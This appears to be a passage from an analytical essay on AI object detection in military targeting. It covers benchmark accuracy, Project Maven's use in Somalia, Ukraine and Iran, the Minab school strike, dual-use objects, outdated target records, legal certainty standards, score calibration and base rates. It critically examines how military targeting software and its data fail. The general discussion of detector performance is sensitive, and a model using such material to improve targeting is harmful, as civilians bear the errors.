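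The best detector in the study reached an average precision of 29.3%, far short of a perfect score. Average precision summarises what share of a detector's detections are correct as its threshold is lowered to find more objects, so the figure is not the percentage of people and vehicles that the detector found. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps sufficiently with the box that a person drew. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it usually must be at least 0.5.

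Size made a large difference. On a stricter measure, which averages results over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, every unmodified model scored at least 58% for large images of people. No model exceeded 10% for small objects filmed from the air, which covered less than about 32 by 32 pixels.

Some of the errors would matter little to a soldier. The human labellers included a tank's gun barrel in the box they drew around it, but a model trained on cars sometimes left the barrel out. The two boxes then overlapped too little, so the result counted as an error even though the model had found the tank. The researchers also note that all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, which makes it hard to separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of location.

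Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved recognition from the air but worsened it at ground level. One model's average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground-level views. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a capable system still needs training on military footage, which is scarce.

In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a model on military images. Their collection has 1,700 drone images and seven labels: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. Most of these labels are much closer to a legal category than "person" or "hospital", since a rocket launcher is military by nature. But "vehicle" doesn't specify whether the user is military or civilian, and "soldier" includes soldiers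 who are wounded or surrendering. The collection has no label for civilians, so the test did not measure whether the model could distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Again with a minimum overlap of 0.5, the study reports average precision of 0.603 for greyscale images, 0.680 for "thermal" images, 0.701 for "night vision" images and 0.694 for images with mild fog and blur. The researchers made the thermal and night images by editing ordinary photographs, not by using thermal or night sensors. For the thermal set, they converted the photographs to greyscale and recoloured them so that bright areas looked hot. A cold white roof would therefore look hot, and a warm engine under dark paint would look cold. For the night set, they brightened the same photographs and tinted them green.

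The recoloured images contain no information about heat, so their higher score must have come from the processing or from chance variation in training. The ranking also depends on the measure, since greyscale had the lowest average precision but the highest F1 score. The study shows that a small detector can learn to find military equipment in altered daylight photographs, but not how well it would perform with real thermal cameras or at night.

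Newer models can search for classes that their builders did not fix beforehand. YOLO-World, one of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested, accepts a list of words and looks for matching objects. It scored 27.1%, a little below the best model. The researchers mention vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, as an underexplored option for this kind of work.

A user could type "military objective" into an object detector that accepts free-text labels and get boxes back. The boxes would reflect how the training captions described similar pictures, so the model would probably mark tanks and miss a baker's van carrying hidden mortar rounds. The user wouldn't need to collect examples of the legal category first, but the model would still lack the facts on which the category depends.

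### Project Maven in use

The American military has used image recognition in war since December 2017, when Project Maven sent its first algorithms to Somalia and to the campaign in Iraq and Syria. Much of the public record comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Manson says in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the software worked poorly at first in Somalia. It assessed each frame of drone video separately, so its markers flickered on and off as it detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

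A specialist in drone video then joined the analysts and helped them adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Such a tool can still be useful for searching, because an analyst can check each marker and dismiss the wrong ones, but it would be a terrible basis for an attack if nobody checked.

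The public accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest. According to Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. These figures measure whether the software named an object correctly, not whether the object was a lawful target.

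The war in Ukraine showed how quickly accuracy can drop in a new setting and engineers can respond. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the models could not handle snow or tanks in early 2022, because nobody had adapted them to either. Contractors retrained them, sometimes overnight, on images of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and the models began to find targets. Kraus reports that the American unit running the system later passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in one day.

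Besides the retraining, the setting probably helped, since nearly every vehicle in an invading armoured column is military. In Somalia, fighters could drive the same cars and trucks as everyone else, so the same software would probably have had a higher false discovery rate there.

More recent numbers in Manson's interviews measure output rather than accuracy. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, and Manson reports that Maven was part of that campaign. Some of the targets presumably came from lists prepared before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But Kraus quotes an officer who used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

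Putting recognition software on the weapon itself has proved harder. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the American drones discussed in the book. Algorithms adapted from Maven could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time, even though a destroyer is large and military by nature.

### A correct detection at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reconstructs an attack about 300 metres from the compound. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

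Three men were in the vehicle. One of them, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were driving home from a day's work at an olive press. Barakat's right arm was blown off, and both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

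The software correctly recognised a vehicle on the road, and Liezenga and colleagues would have scored such a detection as a success. If Barakat's account is correct, the fatal error was about who was in the vehicle and what they were doing.

Better detection can also create more opportunities for this kind of error. Nobody had to decide whether to attack the vehicle until Maven marked it. The commander then had to make a legal judgement under pressure, with little evidence from the marker except that the vehicle was there.

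### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether the software made attacks more or less harmful overall. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia that allow a rough comparison. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars's own version of the investigation, dates Maven's arrival there to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those figures.

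| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from a rise in the number of strikes. If each strike had killed civilians at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have caused about 60 deaths. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike. Maven could have contributed to both changes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks, but so could several policy changes.

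Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without AI. An earlier change also complicates the comparison. According to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, the Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, in the middle of the "before" period.

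The date Maven arrived is also a poor measure of its use, because the analysts in Somalia switched the software off soon after they received it. To separate its effect from that of the new rules, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. In one exception, an official at the American command for the Middle East said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that up to three civilians died in those strikes and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

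Supporters of Maven argue that better recognition protects civilians. A member of its team blamed the delay in putting AI on drone feeds for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 American strike in Kabul, which Maven had not assisted. The argument has some force when attackers fail to notice people in the picture, since a detector can find a person tired analysts missed, but much less when attackers see people clearly and misjudge who they are. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the Airwars data could not rule out a benefit because the strikes that used Maven are still secret.

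## What happens when an object has two uses or changes its use?

A power station can supply an air-defence headquarters and a maternity ward through the same grid. People call such a station a dual-use object, but the law of armed conflict has no separate category for it. According to the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the station either is a military objective or is not. A station that meets both conditions of Article 52(2) is a military objective even if nine-tenths of its electricity goes to homes, because the article sets no minimum share of military use.

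### When one military use is enough

In May 2000 Ethiopian aircraft bombed the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, which engineers were still testing. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two states set up to settle claims from their war, ruled in 2005 that the station was a military objective, with the commission's president dissenting. The majority reasoned that power stations usually matter enough to a state's wartime communications, transport and industry to qualify. It made an exception for plants that are separate from the general grid and supply only places such as hospitals. Applying that exception requires knowing who receives the electricity, which one cannot tell by looking at the turbine hall.

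The same telecommunications cable may carry artillery orders and calls for ambulances. In 1999, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing 16 people. It defended the attack partly by saying that the Yugoslav army used the broadcaster's network for communications. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted that reason but doubted that propaganda alone could justify the attack, so the building's status as a military objective depended largely on the army's use of the network.

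Lawyers disagree about buildings in which only one floor has a military use. In May 2021 Israel destroyed a high-rise in Gaza City after warning the occupants to leave. Israel said that Hamas military intelligence worked there, but the Associated Press, which had its bureau in the building, said it had seen no sign of this. If Israel was right about one floor, some lawyers would treat the tower as a single object, which would make all of it a military objective. Others would treat the floors as separate objects if the attacker has a weapon that can hit one and spare the rest. Article 52(2) gives the second view some support because it mentions partial as well as total destruction.

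Both views count harm to civilians in the tower, but only one counts damage to their flats. On the whole-building view, the entire tower is a military objective, so destroying the other floors is not "damage to civilian objects", and the attacker may leave it out when weighing incidental harm. A program that draws one box around the tower and gives it one label is already applying this view.

A similar dispute is about whether the loss of a civilian service counts under the proportionality rule. Read literally, the rule does not count the blackout that follows an attack on a power station, because the station is not a civilian object. It would still count deaths that the attacker could expect the blackout to cause. American bombing of Iraq's electricity system in 1991 stopped water pumps and sewage treatment, and disease followed. Critics of the literal reading would count the loss of the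 service itself, even without proof that it will cause deaths.

International judges have also disagreed about attacks on objects with two uses. Croat forces shelled the Old Bridge in Mostar until it collapsed in November 1993. Bosnian army soldiers had been using the bridge, and residents had depended on it for food and medicine. In 2013, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that the bridge was a military objective but found its destruction disproportionate, partly because it isolated those residents. In 2017, appeals judges reversed the resulting finding of wanton destruction, reasoning that destroying the bridge had offered a definite military advantage.

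A classifier with only two labels, "military objective" and "civilian object", would not report the civilian use of an object it labelled a military objective, but an officer planning an attack needs to know about both uses. Separate outputs, such as "supplies a barracks" and "supplies a hospital", would be more useful.

Attackers have detected one use of a building and missed the other. In 1991 American planners identified the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad as a command post from signs such as camouflage paint and barbed wire. Families were sleeping inside when the bombs hit. The attack killed more than 400 civilians (Reuters, 2026).

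### Identical images, opposite labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 electricity substations built to the same design, 300 supply military sites and meet the legal test for military objectives, while the other 700 supply only homes and shops. They look the same from above, so an image classifier has to give them all the same label. If it labels them all civilian, it misses 300 military objectives. If it labels them all military, 700 of the 1,000 reported targets are civilian objects, a false discovery rate of 70%.

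More generally, let p be the share of military objectives among all the objects that produce the same image. No classifier that sees only the image can have an error rate on those objects below

min(p, 1 − p).

For the substations, the minimum is 30%. The program could instead report a score of 0.3 for each of them. That score would be correct as a statistic about the group, but an officer could not use it to tell which 300 are military. A million more training images would only make the estimate of the 30% more exact.

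Sharper images help if the difference in use leaves a visible trace, such as an overhead line running to a barracks. If the cables are underground, even a very detailed image of a transformer will not show where the current goes. A wiring diagram would separate the two groups because it records that difference.

### Labels that expire

When objects change use, their labels go out of date, and the errors build up with time. If a share r of the sites on a target list changes status each year, and none changes back, then after t years the share of wrong labels is

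1 − (1 − r)^t.

If 2% of the correct labels became wrong each year, an invented rate, about 6% of all labels would be wrong after three years, 13% after seven and 33% after twenty. These are plausible ages for real records. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to maintain American target records. The analyst said that internal rules required developed targets to be revalidated every three to five years, but that facility records had gone years without review. American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

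Outdated labels can also spoil training. If engineers took their labels from a target list that no one had updated, pictures of playgrounds might still be labeled "military facility". Adding more pictures labeled from the same list would teach the classifier the same mistakes.

A person's protection from attack can change within minutes. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians lose this protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer may be attacked while helping to fire a mortar, but one who did so last month and has since gone back to farming is generally protected again. Lawyers disagree about when participation begins and ends, and about how to treat people who fight repeatedly. In the ICRC's view, someone whose continuous function in an armed group is to fight is a member of the group's forces and may be attacked even between battles.

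Protection can also begin in the middle of a fight. An attacker may not target soldiers who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender, or who are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A classifier's identification of someone as a soldier ten seconds ago may therefore still be correct but no longer determine whether it is lawful to shoot them.

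### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy, in a building that had once been part of the compound. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a representative of Iranian teachers' unions who told Amnesty that the building had earlier been the compound's command headquarters. If so, its use very probably made it a military objective at that time.

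Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) used satellite images to trace the building's separation from the base. The table combines their findings with the American analyst's note described in The Decoder.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | The building stands inside the base's outer wall, near raised guard posts. |
| February to September 2016 | A new inner wall cuts the building off from the base. Street entrances open and two watchtowers disappear. |
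| August 2017 | Lines for a football pitch are visible in the yard. |
| 2019 | An American intelligence analyst notes changes at the site. |
| December 2025 | People are visible in front of the school, and the yard and walls appear to have newer paint. |
| 28 February 2026 | The strike hits the school. |

The analyst made the note in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, other staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

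Accounts of what the database contained differ. In *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (Washington Post, 2026), one person said that the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the Americans had hit the school by mistake or had believed it to be the depot. The New York Times (2026) reported that the coding the DIA passed to Central Command (Centcom), the American command for the Middle East, labelled the school building a military target.

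These versions involve different errors. If the attackers aimed at a depot and hit the school, they misidentified the target, as NATO did when it bombed the Chinese embassy. If they aimed at the school building because an old record still listed it as military, they relied on outdated information. The physical evidence fits the second version better. Human Rights Watch found that guided weapons had directly struck at least eight structures, including the school, and concluded that stray munitions were an unlikely explanation. The factory label raises a further problem because a factory is not a military objective unless it contributes to military action.

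In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported a different description of the site from the head of Centcom, who said that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. A civilian building inside a base may qualify as a military objective because of its location, so it could matter whether the school was still inside. But the school had its own entrances, and a wall separated it from the base. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of military use and argues that the school's location alone did not make it a lawful target. Even if the building had qualified, the attackers would have had to consider the children inside before striking.

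Iran also bears some responsibility. Amnesty International argues that the Iranian authorities should not have placed a school next to a military compound, because defenders must also take feasible precautions. Even if Iran failed to do so, the attacker would still have a duty to verify the target.

### How many people died?

No independent source has established the number of dead. Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026) records that state media first reported five deaths, then raised the figure in steps to 85. By that evening officials reported 108 dead students, and the local prosecutor announced 148 dead. In early March the authorities put the total at 168.

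The judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Woodcock and Dorsey use 120 and give a total of at least 157 dead, including at least 26 staff. Iranian officials quoted by Reuters put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 people in total, to Iranian state media. The 168 may be the earlier total of all deaths, which someone later mistook for the number of children.

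Iran's internet shutdown and the lack of access to the site prevented outsiders from checking these figures. By 7 March Human Rights Watch had gathered 82 names from official and other lists, burial materials and photographs. At least 63 of them appeared to be children, a minimum based only on the names available in the first week. Later counts differ widely, but all include well over a hundred children killed.

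The time of the strike is uncertain too. The provincial governor put it at 10:45 a.m., and a satellite image shows the school intact at 10:23. A father told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first explosion came. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and after the first attacks elsewhere in the country, staff had begun calling parents to collect their children. With an up-to-date record of the building, the planners would have known to expect children there at that hour.

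### What part did AI play?

The American and Israeli militaries both used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. The American version also used Anthropic's language model Claude. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The report does not establish that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades and that the site was probably already on a list.

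Early accounts mostly blamed people and the records they kept. In a 12 March statement, Human Rights Watch (2026) cited a report that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign to report that the people who built the target lists overlooked changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database.

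Albergotti adds that AI probably would not have made the same error, because software can compare images and search public sources much faster than people can. This is reasonable as a claim about the software's abilities, but by Albergotti's own account, reviewers would normally have requested a computer comparison of the images only after noticing an anomaly. Reviewers with only an old record and a picture of a building would have had little reason to request one.

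In July Woodcock and Dorsey argued that AI had not necessarily created the faulty intelligence but had carried it into operations faster and on a larger scale, leaving fewer chances to check it. They therefore rejected the choice between human error and machine error. They cited reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets within 96 hours. Their argument explains how a bad record could lead to one of many bad strikes. It was weaker as evidence about Minab, because nobody had yet shown that the staff handling this target would have checked it more carefully without the software.

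Bloomberg's September 2026 report on the Pentagon's unreleased review supplied some of that missing evidence. The Russian newspaper Ведомости, in an item headed *Bloomberg* (2026), lists the causes of the attack on an Iranian primary school as outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI. A fuller summary from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published on the news site 凤凰网 as *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), cites American officials as saying that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

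The September account repeats the main points of the earlier ones, that the building's record was out of date, the analyst's 2019 note was in an unconnected system, and commercial images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. It adds that nobody caught the mistake in time because staff believed the software was checking the age and consistency of the data. The software's maker says this was not its function. That is a failure in the use of AI even if every algorithm worked as designed. None of these accounts describes an image classifier mistaking the school for a military building.

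The reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, for "expediency" at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, it is odd that Centcom staff were relying on Maven to alert them. Perhaps the alerts did not carry over from one system to the other, or the commanders knew about them and the staff did not. Connecting the systems would help staff who never saw the warnings, but would do little to stop commanders who saw them and went ahead.

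A warning about age also shows only that a record is old, not that the building has become a school. According to the former DIA analyst whom Woodcock and Dorsey cite, the United States had hundreds of thousands of possible targets in Iran but had completed the full preparatory work on very few. If most records were overdue for review, the warning would have appeared on most of them, and officers in a hurry could easily have learned to ignore it.

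### An investigation without a published report

The evidence about AI's role comes largely from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has kept its findings secret. A White House spokesperson promised on 10 March that the Defense Department would release a full report. According to Cohen, a general from outside Centcom submitted findings to the command in April, and Centcom then kept them. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

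Centcom also lacked a standard source of evidence. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. In the last stage, they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered that stage for Minab by early July. One American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

Amnesty International USA reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. By early December 2026, the Pentagon had apparently still not published it.

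Not every mistaken attack breaks the law. Attackers must do only what is feasible to verify a target, which depends on the time and information they have. The United States chose when the war would start, the building had been a school for years, and a US analyst had noticed the change. Unless the unpublished report shows otherwise, checking the site again seems to have been feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey go further, saying that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than accidental.

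### Data that could reveal a change of use

A series of dated images would have been the most direct help in Minab. Software could compare each target's latest image with the one used to label it, and send the record back for review if they differed. The new wall, the entrances and the pitch would all have triggered a review. Someone would still have to interpret the changes, because new construction alone does not show that a building has become civilian. Human Rights Watch found that the military part of the compound also gained inner walls and gates between 2022 and 2025. Images would not help if an army moved its staff into a school without changing the outside of the building.

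Public maps, websites and business listings can provide the missing description. Reuters found the school's website in an online archive, and Albergotti notes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times investigation suggest automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. A school listed at the target's coordinates is a reason to stop and look again, but the absence of a listing proves very little. Public signs can also be ambiguous. A sign at one entrance to the Minab compound read "Cultural and Educational Complex" and carried the IRGC's logo.

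Communications data could reveal activity inside a building. Military radio traffic from a supposed school would support classifying it as a military objective, while the phones of parents arriving every afternoon would support classifying it as a civilian object. The data might also distinguish two identical telephone exchanges by showing which one carries an army's messages. However, encryption can hide whose messages they are, and the data may be unavailable when an attacker needs it. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% on the day of the Minab strike, according to monitoring figures that Human Rights Watch cites.

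The American military also keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected places. Even if the classifier doesn't improve, software can correct its mistakes by blocking any target whose coordinates match an entry on the list. Like a target list, a no-strike list goes out of date unless someone adds each new school and removes places that have lost their protection. It also has to reach the people who attack. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the American strike in October 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. That facility, a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft's crew had taken off without the list.

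## How sure must an attacker be, and can a score express it?

An attacker rarely has complete and current information about a target, so Additional Protocol I has two rules for cases of doubt. Article 50(1) says that if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets the presumption, described earlier, that normally civilian objects such as houses and schools are not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its rule.

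States have long attacked targets about which they had some doubt, so Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a literal reading of the rules, under which any doubt would forbid an attack. The delegates who drafted the rules left the required level of certainty open. Australia proposed that the presumption that a person is a civilian should last until their status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed ending it once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments.

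Few dispute that an attacker may not act on speculation. Beyond that minimum, states word the standard differently. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information available from all sources. The manual adds that this rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops, so how much doubt counts as substantial depends partly on the danger they face. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, cites another passage of the same manual. Under that passage, a commander does not automatically violate distinction when a target turns out to be civilian, provided that the commander made reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviewed it and concluded in good faith that the target was military.

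Until 2023 the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series quotes the earlier manual's objection that a presumption would require more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that they are attacking a military objective, but the manual rejects any fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

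Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, argues in another post for the Lieber Institute that a presumption means little until people know what rebuts it. Jurors who hear that a defendant is presumed innocent also hear how strong the proof of guilt must be. Corn would have preferred the manual to name reasonableness as the standard, because "good faith" normally describes an honest belief, and a commander can honestly believe something that no reasonable commander would. A military lawyer, also writing for the Lieber Institute, objected on practical grounds. Some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a lawyer who advises a commander to presume civilian status needs to be able to explain how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

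A classifier's match is information, so it could count against the presumption. A commander who knows that most of the program's matches are wrong cannot honestly believe that something is a target because of one match alone. But if nobody has told the commander about the error rate, that belief could be honest, and a test of good faith alone might excuse the attack.

### Why one level of certainty may not fit every attack

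Armed forces do set levels of certainty in their own orders. American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "positive identification", which their rules defined as reasonable certainty that a target was legitimate. A 2013 White House policy demanded "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss regard such standards as policy, which can be stricter than the law, and argue that the law itself has no fixed threshold. In their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express this as a condition for a lawful attack:

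V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm).

V(effect) is the value of what the attacker wants to achieve, and P(effect) is the probability of achieving it. V(harm) is the weight of the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the attacker has misidentified the target, and P(harm) is the probability of that harm. P(effect) is the product of the probability that the identification is correct, the probability that the weapon destroys the target, and the strength of the link between that destruction and the wider effect. For example, killing an insurgent commander achieves little if a capable deputy takes over the next day.

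The formula becomes simpler if the weapon is equally likely to destroy a military or a civilian target, and destroying a real target achieves the whole effect. If p is the probability that the identification is correct, the condition becomes p × V(effect) > (1 − p) × V(harm), or

p > V(harm) / [V(effect) + V(harm)].

If the harm from a mistake equals the value of the target, the attacker must be more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 80% if the harm is four times the target's value, and falls to 20% if the target's value is four times the harm.

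Schmitt and Schauss offer the formula as a way of thinking, not as a calculation to perform, and accept that nobody can put an exact value on the effect of an attack. But the 20% case would allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, which is very hard to reconcile with a rule that doubtful cases count as civilians. The simplification isn't the only source of this problem, because Schmitt and Schauss also write that disrupting enemy command may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

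The legal scholar Adil Haque also lets the required certainty vary but sets a higher minimum. The attacker must always reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary. That might be enough to attack an insurgent leader, but attacking a member who does minor administrative work might require near certainty. Haque relies on the moral principle that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings philosophy into the law. They may be right, but Haque's minimum gives the presumption some effect.

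A classifier usually applies one threshold to everything it examines. An army could set a higher threshold for houses than for missile launchers, which would capture some of the variation these scholars have in mind. Someone would still have to judge how much harm a mistake could do on a particular street at a particular hour, and what the army would gain from the attack.

Schmitt and Schauss hold that even an attacker who has reached the required level of certainty must use feasible means to resolve any remaining doubt that is more than speculative. Voss cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which even "slight doubt" obliges planners to call for more information. Whether a score is high enough to permit an attack could therefore depend on whether a further check is feasible.

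### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier's score must at least be calibrated before 0.9 can mean a 90% chance that the target is lawful. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the buildings that score 0.9 belong to the class the program was trained to find.

A program can be good at ranking buildings and still be badly calibrated. It might rank nearly all the buildings that belong to a class above the rest while giving every building too high a score. To test for this, engineers group labelled examples by score and count how many in each group belong to the class. If only 70% of the buildings that score around 0.9 belong to it, the engineers can add a correction that turns 0.9 into 0.7. This makes the scores more accurate without changing the order of the buildings.

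The correction is reliable only under conditions like those of the test. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, illustrate this with invented scenarios about software that detects small drones by radar. In one, an army asks for 85% accuracy and the manufacturer reports that figure, but the software was trained only on data from clear weather and an employee manipulated the result. A hailstorm then makes the radar trigger too early, the commander trusts it, and the army loses its base. In another, software trained on fixed-wing drones misses one with rotors. Maven's early trouble with snow in Ukraine shows that such problems also occur in practice. Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register the design of their tests in advance, so that buyers can find out which conditions an accuracy figure covers. Human Rights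 Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

Calibration can fail when the share of buildings that are military changes, even if the weather, the sensor and the targets stay the same. Suppose engineers calibrated a program on a collection in which half the buildings were military. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a building is military. In a city where only one building in 100 is military, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same image gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The program will still show 0.9 unless someone adjusts it for the new city.

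A calibrated score gives the probability that a label applies, but the label may differ from legal status, as in the earlier example of civilians wearing surplus army jackets. Lawyers also disagree about which members of an armed group an attacker may target. Schmitt and Schauss would include all members except medical and religious personnel, while the ICRC would include only those whose continuous function is to fight. Suppose that 30% of a group's members don't have that function, and that a perfectly calibrated program gives someone a 0.9 probability of membership. If the score is unrelated to members' roles, the probability that the person is a lawful target because of membership is close to 0.9 on the first view and 0.63 on the second.

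Expressing certainty in words causes trouble too. Voss explains that American intelligence analysts distinguish between how likely something is and how confident they are in that judgement, though they sometimes mix the two. Under their standards, "likely" can mean as little as 55%, which may surprise a commander. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, the officer who could approve it heard that the strike team was "beyond reasonably certain" that a vehicle matched the threat it was tracking. The driver was an aid worker, and seven of the ten civilians who died were children. The Air Force's inspector general listed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, among the causes. A numerical score would have been better only if someone had checked how often such scores were right.

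### Rare targets and wrong matches

The truck-finding program described earlier had 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, but most of its matches were wrong because trucks were rare. The table applies the same rates to a hypothetical city of 10,000 buildings and varies only the number of military objectives.

| Military objectives in the city | Marked correctly | Marked wrongly | Share of marks that are wrong |
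|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 17% |

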